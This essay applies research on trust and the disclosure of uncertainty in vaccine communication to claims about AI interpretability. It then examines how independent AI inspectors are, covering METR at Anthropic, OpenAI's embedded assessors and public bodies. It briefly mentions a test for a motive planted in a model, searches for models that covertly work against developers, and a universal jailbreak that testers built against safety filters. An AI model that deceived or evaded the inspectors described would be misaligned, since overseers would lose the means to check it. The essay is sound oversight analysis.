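People may trust a frank expert and still be less willing to follow their advice. Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues (2021) compared vague, reassuring messages about COVID-19 vaccines with messages that openly described good or bad features. They registered their plans in advance and studied more than 13,000 people, half Danish and half American (Aarhus University, *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*). Frank statements about drawbacks made people less willing to accept a vaccine but increased their trust in health authorities. Vague reassurance did not increase acceptance, and it lowered trust and encouraged belief in conspiracy theories.

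Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*, tested balanced messages, which covered both benefits and drawbacks. They rewrote a UK National Health Service text that called COVID-19 vaccines safe and effective to include figures on effectiveness and side effects, uncertainties, and corrections of likely misunderstandings. Unvaccinated adults trusted the two versions about equally and were equally willing to be vaccinated after reading either. People who already doubted the vaccines trusted the balanced version more, while the strongest supporters, about 14 percent of the sample, trusted it slightly less. In a second experiment, on nuclear power, people trusted the balanced message more, but those who read the persuasive one supported nuclear power more strongly.

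The nuclear result shows why an official might be tempted to leave out the drawbacks, since a persuasive message may win more support even when people trust it less. But a fall in support isn't necessarily a failure of communication. In *The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception*, people who learned that the evidence for wearing eye protection against COVID-19 was of low quality trusted the information less, and were less inclined to wear eye protection, than people who learned that the evidence was of high quality. This is an appropriate response to weak evidence. Likewise, a minister who becomes less willing to rely on a clean scan of an AI model after hearing the miss rate has understood what that rate means.

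Leaving out drawbacks may also do lasting damage, though the evidence for this is weaker. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports a survey of 763 people hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. Almost 35 percent said scientists' and politicians' statements had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general, and about 61 percent of those felt key information had been missing. However, people who already distrust officials may blame them for scepticism that has other causes.

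### Whether to disclose disagreement

Much of the uncertainty about AI internals comes from disagreement among experts, which may be harder to disclose without losing trust than uncertainty in the data, such as error ranges and probabilities. Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice (2020) reviewed experiments on science communication and found that describing uncertainty in the data usually had positive effects or none, but describing disagreement among experts tended to have negative ones.

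A 2025 special issue of the philosophy journal *Diametros* carried a debate about whether experts should disclose their disagreements anyway. The debate centred on the UK vaccine committee's decision in September 2021 not to recommend COVID-19 vaccines for all healthy 12- to 15-year-olds. The committee thought the medical benefit was small and was uncertain how much harm a rare heart inflammation might cause. American officials had recommended the vaccines, and the UK government soon authorised them, partly to limit disruption to schools.

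In *Expertise, disagreement, and trust in vaccine science and policy* (2023), Giubilini, Gur-Arie and Jamrozik argue that experts should tell the public when a reasonable minority of their colleagues disagree, and which value judgements their advice relies on. An expert who sounds certain may gain trust at first but lose more later if she is wrong. They cite a dengue vaccine that some countries introduced despite one group's warnings of harm. When that harm occurred, trust in vaccines in general fell sharply in the affected communities.

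Schüklenk (2024), in *Expertise and Expert Authority*, replies that nobody knows whether admitting disagreement over COVID-19 vaccines would have raised or lowered public confidence. He also asks when officials may reasonably ignore a minority, since almost every treatment has an opponent with a medical degree. People with HIV died after dissenting experts persuaded them to refuse treatment.

Another objection is that outsiders may misunderstand what they see. In *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, Watson (2025) says that leaked emails between climate scientists at the University of East Anglia damaged trust because the public mistook normal scientific conduct for wrongdoing. The case is less relevant to deliberate disclosure, because the scientists had not written the emails for the public or explained what they meant. In *Glass Hospitals*, Almassi (2025) concludes that experts owe people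 interpretation more than transparency. For instance, a doctor needn't raise Wakefield's discredited claims with every parent, but should discuss them with one who is worried about autism.

Almassi also borrows a test of when silence is wrong from the philosopher Annette Baier. Trust is corrupt if it depends on something that would destroy it if the trusting person found out. By this test, a company may leave most of its laboratory notes out of a public statement. But if it announces a clean scan without mentioning that the method usually misses hidden motives, it is relying on the public's ignorance.

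Popa (2025), in *Handling Disagreement in Vaccine Research*, accepts the case for disclosure but thinks people also need to know that institutions will resolve the disagreement fairly, by hearing the minority and considering the public's interests. She distinguishes a specific concern, such as a request for more data on one side effect, from the kind of doubt tobacco companies raised to postpone action indefinitely. Legislators can apply this distinction by asking anyone who cites uncertainty about AI, whether to resist a law or to demand a ban, what evidence would be enough and how anyone could get it.

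Explaining a disagreement can also make it look smaller. According to Nowak's *Expertise, Trust and Transparency in Vaccine Policy*, the philosopher Lucie White argues that British and American vaccine advisers reached different conclusions mainly because the British committee considered only the children's health, while the Americans considered the whole population. Watson treats the same case as a dispute about facts. If White is right, parents who heard only that experts disagreed would have thought the science more divided than it was.

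The experiments only partly answer Schüklenk. They show that experts can usually give a range, or describe drawbacks alongside benefits, without losing much trust. But none of the experiments with vaccine messages tested telling people that experts were divided, and Gustafson and Rice's review suggests that this would reduce trust. Disclosing the disagreement still seems worthwhile when it affects the decision, because people who discover it later may feel that someone hid it from them. Panels can make the disagreement easier to judge by publishing the minority's reasons, as *Information and deliberation in the Covid-19 crisis and in the climate crisis* recommends.

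### Stating uncertainty about AI internals

Nobody seems to have run these experiments on claims about AI internals, but the results suggest that "nobody understands these models" is a poor way to be candid. Like the vague warnings, it doesn't indicate how much uncertainty there is. Specialists can usually say something more exact, such as what they can explain, how often a method failed in tests, and which question they disagree about. If nobody has measured a miss rate, they should say so. Inventing a range to sound more precise would be worse than a vague warning.

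Uncertainty that researchers state carefully may still disappear before it reaches the public. Petroc Sumner and colleagues (2014) compared 462 press releases on health research from 20 British universities with the original papers and the resulting news stories. About a third of the releases made stronger claims about cause and effect than the papers did. When a release exaggerated, 81 percent of the news stories did too, compared with 18 percent when it didn't. This is a correlation, but it is what we would expect if reporters relied on press releases. The researchers found little evidence that exaggeration won more coverage, so press offices may gain nothing by it.

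Anthropic's test of natural language autoencoders, in which AI agents searched for a planted motive, shows how much trust a claim about AI could lose in the same way. The company's announcement gave the success rates, and its researchers' paper also disclosed that the agents received a hint about where to look and that the grading rule was relaxed.

Suppose a press office shortened this to "New tool makes AI investigators four times better at uncovering hidden motives". The comparison is accurate for this test, but it leaves out the failure rate of at least 85 percent. "Hidden motives" also makes one planted motive sound like a general class of dangers. A newspaper might then run the headline "Scientists can now read AI's secret thoughts", which doesn't mention the test. A reader would reasonably conclude that a company could scan its model to find out whether the model was plotting something.

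A reporter could instead write:

Anthropic researchers trained an older Claude model to have a hidden motive, then had AI agents look for it. Agents using a new tool that turns the model's internal activity into English found the motive in 12 to 15 percent of attempts, compared with less than 3 percent without it. The researchers already knew roughly where in the model to look. This is good evidence that the tool helped in this test, but nobody knows how often it would find a motive that developed by accident, and failing to find one would not show that a model is safe.

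This version makes clear that the researchers were looking for one particular fault, at the fifth of the six levels of understanding, and had not shown that a model was free of faults. It gives the conditions that made the search easier and expresses high confidence only in the comparison they tested. It leaves out the grading rule, which specialists would want but which matters less to most readers than the failure rate. If there is room only for a headline, "New AI tool sometimes finds a planted motive, but usually misses it" is short and much harder to misread.

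## Whether those who inspect AI models can be independent

The figures in that news story all come from Anthropic, and outsiders can't repeat the test without the altered model. An inspector, meaning a person or body that a company allows to examine its models to check its claims, could repeat it. But inspectors depend on the company for access and sometimes for money, so a non-expert also has to ask how free inspectors are to report what they find.

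### What an inspector needs

Black-box access is enough to check many claims about behaviour. If a company says its model lies in 5 percent of a certain kind of conversation, an inspector can hold a thousand such conversations and count the lies. Now suppose the company says that a particular pattern of activations causes the lies. To test this, the inspector needs:

- the weights, to run the model herself, alter it and compare it with a copy whose weights are random;
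- the activations, to look for the pattern and suppress it;
- the training data and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), to find out where the pattern came from and whether the company trained the model to pass this kind of test;
- enough computing power, and colleagues who know how to use all this.

With only a chat window, she would have to take the company's word that the pattern exists. She couldn't even be sure that the model answering her was the one customers use.

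Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors with access to a model's internals can attack it more effectively and interpret it more thoroughly, and that they also need information about how the company built and tested it. Two years later, Orgad and colleagues still describe access as a barrier, since much of the concern is about models with secret weights. Skill is another barrier, because interpretability methods require deep knowledge of model internals and specialised software. A legislature that secured access for its inspectors would gain little unless it also hired people with this skill.

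Some evidence suggests that deeper access helps. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the company gave government testers versions of its models with no safeguards, as well as the scores its filters assigned to messages. The testers developed a universal jailbreak, one that works for many different harmful requests, and Anthropic restructured the filters instead of only blocking that attack. This is the company's own account, it concerns filters around the model rather than the model's internals, and it doesn't compare these testers with others who had less access.

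Inspectors may also learn a lot from documents. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of a report that Anthropic wrote in August 2026. The public version said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two, and the company thought a higher figure was plausible. An outside evaluator who read the private version calculated from one of its indicators that research was going 1.97 times as fast. The public statement was compatible with these estimates, but a reader could equally have taken it to mean 1.3. A company could describe the miss rate of a safety test just as loosely.

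### METR at Anthropic

METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

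METR takes no payment for such work, though companies give it free access to their models. It also seems to have a large say in what it examines. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes three subjects: whether a company's models are misaligned, whether its AI agents could do serious harm without anyone noticing, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. METR's first report from this period covered the third. METR publishes its own conclusions, and Anthropic can't veto them (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but Anthropic can require redactions.

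METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and that it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence, and list which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

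METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. This makes the loss more serious, because other specialists need to see ambiguous evidence to know whether they would interpret it the same way. If the evidence had been clear, an honest inspector's summary would have been nearly as good.

METR has nevertheless publicly contradicted its host, Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had said publicly that an earlier risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion, and that it expected Anthropic to revise the public version. These criticisms suggest that METR wasn't only trying to please the company, but nobody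 has yet seen what would happen if it found a danger serious enough to delay a profitable release.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has granted. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisors.

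The social ties would matter less if METR could publish its evidence, because outsiders could then check whether it had been too lenient. Anthropic's power to end the arrangement is harder to remedy. METR refuses payment, which protects it from financial pressure, but it needs access more than money, and only Anthropic can provide access.

Anthropic has a second embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, on quite different terms. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays for this work directly and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Stanciuc also reports that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A month later, Anthropic wrote that evaluators shouldn't depend financially or operationally on the company they evaluate. Accenture's revenue is around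 $70 billion a year, so it could survive losing Anthropic as a client, but the loss might be harder for the partners running the project. Anthropic concedes that the money should come from a pooled fund or from government, and says it is paying because neither source exists yet.

### OpenAI's four assessors

In September 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised outside evaluators "employee level" access. The pilot that followed in November appeared much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. Each gets the access that it and OpenAI agree its task requires, which may include checkpoints, source code, training data and conversations with staff.

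Their tasks differ. Apollo Research is looking for signs that models covertly work against their developers. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation. METR, which takes no payment here either, will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. OpenAI chose the run, but METR sets its own priorities within it. Goodfire will study the models' internals.

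The terms for Apollo Research are the easiest to compare with METR's at Anthropic:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six | Six, for four months |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Limited to the agreed task |
| Who publishes | METR | Apollo Research, in two reports |
| What the company can withhold | Confidential information | Confidential information, including evidence for the conclusions |
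| What the inspector can do about it | Disclose redactions and whether findings depended on them | Explain how redactions limit the conclusions |

According to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. But the terms also restrict what Apollo Research can publish from its conversations with employees. If an engineer mentions that her team skipped a safety check, Apollo Research can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo Research may report the refusal. The rule prevents one person's mistaken remark from becoming a public finding, but it also gives the company control over the kind of information that an embedded inspector is best placed to hear.

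Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits "meta-transparency". This right is valuable to non-experts because they can understand that a company withheld half the results without understanding the test. A committee that receives one of these reports should read the section on limits first.

OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, one of the principles listed in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). This is reasonable when a finding would show criminals how to misuse a model, but without a deadline, a request for delay could have the same effect as a veto. In October, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they were worried about trade secrets, as described in *AI labs sought control over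 what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026).

Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the industry closely, welcomes the pilot as a voluntary step with credible partners, but says it doesn't fulfil Altman's promise. Both judgements seem right. The agreements give the public more than it had a year ago, when companies usually invited outsiders to test a nearly finished model for a short time.

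### An assessor that OpenAI considered buying

Of the assessors, Goodfire does the work most directly relevant to claims about internals, and it has the most obvious conflict of interest. It sells interpretability tools and services, and The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI had been talking to it in recent months about an acquisition or a partnership. Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher who argues that most neurons have one main function.

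Mowshowitz relays a report that the price under discussion was more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the offer down because it believed it could be more valuable on its own. If so, this is some evidence that its owners care about more than a quick sale. The conflict of interest remains, because OpenAI could make another offer, and a partnership would also be worth a lot to a young company. A company hoping for either has a reason not to embarrass its potential buyer or partner.

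Goodfire would have a second conflict of interest even if the talks had never happened. Like other interpretability researchers, it has an incentive to report that its methods work, and its income depends on customers believing this.

Neither company seems to have publicly answered the concern about the talks, though OpenAI's rules for assessors do cover conflict disclosure and cooling-off periods. The conflict is less troubling given how OpenAI describes Goodfire's role. Goodfire will publish some findings, but they are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to monitor and repair models during training. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. A contractor can do excellent work for a client, and OpenAI has good reason to want its training problems found. The conflict becomes a problem only if OpenAI or a politician later cites Goodfire's work as independent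 proof that a model is safe.

If Goodfire reports a serious fault in an OpenAI model, its conflict of interest makes the report more credible, because Goodfire had a reason to stay silent. If it reports finding nothing, the conflict is a strong reason for doubt, and a second team should repeat the search. No second team currently has that assignment. The other three assessors may examine some internals, but their published tasks concern behaviour, monitoring and the quality of OpenAI's tests.

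Finding a second team would be hard. Few people can do this work, and many of them have worked for a leading AI company, hope to, or have friends there. A rule that excluded everyone with such a connection might leave no competent inspectors.

### Public inspectors

Governments can employ inspectors who have no investors and don't need the companies' business. The UK's AISI and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) both test models that companies volunteer. Anthropic has given both access to its models at several stages of development. Government inspectors also know things that few private ones do, such as how intelligence agencies analyse threats.

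Publicly funded inspectors can disagree with a company without risking their funding, as AISI did with Anthropic over the newer Claude models. But a company that dislikes AISI's or CAISI's conclusions can stop inviting them, as it can with METR.

The European Union has gone further by giving its AI Office the power to evaluate general-purpose models without a company's invitation. The Office can use this power if the company's documents don't give it enough information or if it suspects a serious risk across the EU. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code. If a company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The law mentions programming interfaces and "further appropriate technical means" but not weights or activations, so the first serious inspection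 may begin with a dispute over what those words cover. The Office also needs staff who can use the access it gets.

In the United States, three major proposals were before Congress in early December 2026, none of them law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models. They differ in how much they would require:

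- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make developers obtain approval before they release an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to Amodei's comparison with banks, because the company could no longer choose its inspectors or send them away. Anthropic has circulated its own bill. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), that bill would not require evaluators to have a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophe was imminent.

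Public inspectors have conflicts too. The Commerce Department's job includes promoting American business, and it might hesitate to hold back a leading exporter. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and Congress split it up in 1974 partly because people doubted it could do both. An inspectorate can also lose its independence quickly if one official can replace its members, as the health secretary did with the US vaccine committee. Private inspectors are less exposed to that danger, which is a reason to have both kinds.

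### Designing an oversight body

Much of an inspector's independence depends on choices that legislators can make without understanding interpretability. An inspector paid by the company she inspects may lose her next contract if she reports a fault. Legislators could avoid this by making every large developer pay into a common fund and letting the oversight body, not the developer, choose who inspects whom. Anthropic recommends something close to this. The law would also have to guarantee access to the models, or developers could still lock out an inspector whose funding is secure.

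An inspectorate that could demand a model's weights but had no specialists would have to rely on the company's engineers to interpret them. It needs staff who can train a sparse autoencoder, suppress a pattern of activations and run the same analysis on a network with random weights. Most such people work for the companies and earn far more than civil servants, so the inspectorate would need to pay unusually well. It could hire from industry but bar staff, for a period, from inspecting a former employer or joining a company they have just inspected. Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face says in the EconoTimes report that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

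Even skilled inspectors have blind spots, so it helps to use rival teams. Suppose one team catches 58 percent of faults, like the better audit in the earlier example. If a second team catches as many and its misses are unrelated to the first team's, both will miss about 18 percent of faults (0.42 × 0.42), so together they will catch about 82 percent. If both use the same tools on the same layer of the model, they will tend to miss the same faults, and the second team will add much less. The body should therefore choose teams that favour different methods, and let them compare notes only after each has written down its findings. It could also test the teams with blind audits.

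If inspectors have no right to publish, more inspections could make matters worse. Suppose a company hires five such teams to examine a faulty model and can choose which report to release. The chance that at least one team misses the fault, giving the company a clean report to show, is 1 − 0.58^5, or about 93 percent. To prevent this, the oversight body could list every inspection publicly before it begins and require a report on each by a fixed date. Researchers who find flaws in ordinary software often give the maker 90 days to fix them before publishing.

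Trade secrets will still justify some redactions. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that inspectors should publish as much of their evidence as they can, partly so that outsiders can tell good inspectors from lenient ones. Cotra, who works with METR, accepts that disclosure will never be complete. Her group's report on one incident described its methods but left out its prompts and code. When a company insists on removing important evidence, a second inspector with no stake in the first one's conclusions could read the full report and state publicly whether the evidence supports those conclusions.

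Cotra also warns against expecting inspectors only to verify what companies say, because many of their safety claims are too vague to confirm or refute. An oversight body could require a company to state its claims precisely enough to answer the six questions a committee would ask about any test.

Inspectors will disagree, and a single agreed verdict can hide this. Brinsa reports that most of the METR staff who worked on the October assessment thought Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks. The word "most" shows that the team wasn't unanimous. An oversight body should also publish how many inspectors dissented, what they would have concluded and why, with names where possible. A minister who wants to approve a model could then see, for example, that two of the six inspectors had objected to the miss rate. If a fault appeared a year later, anyone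 could look up who had expected it.
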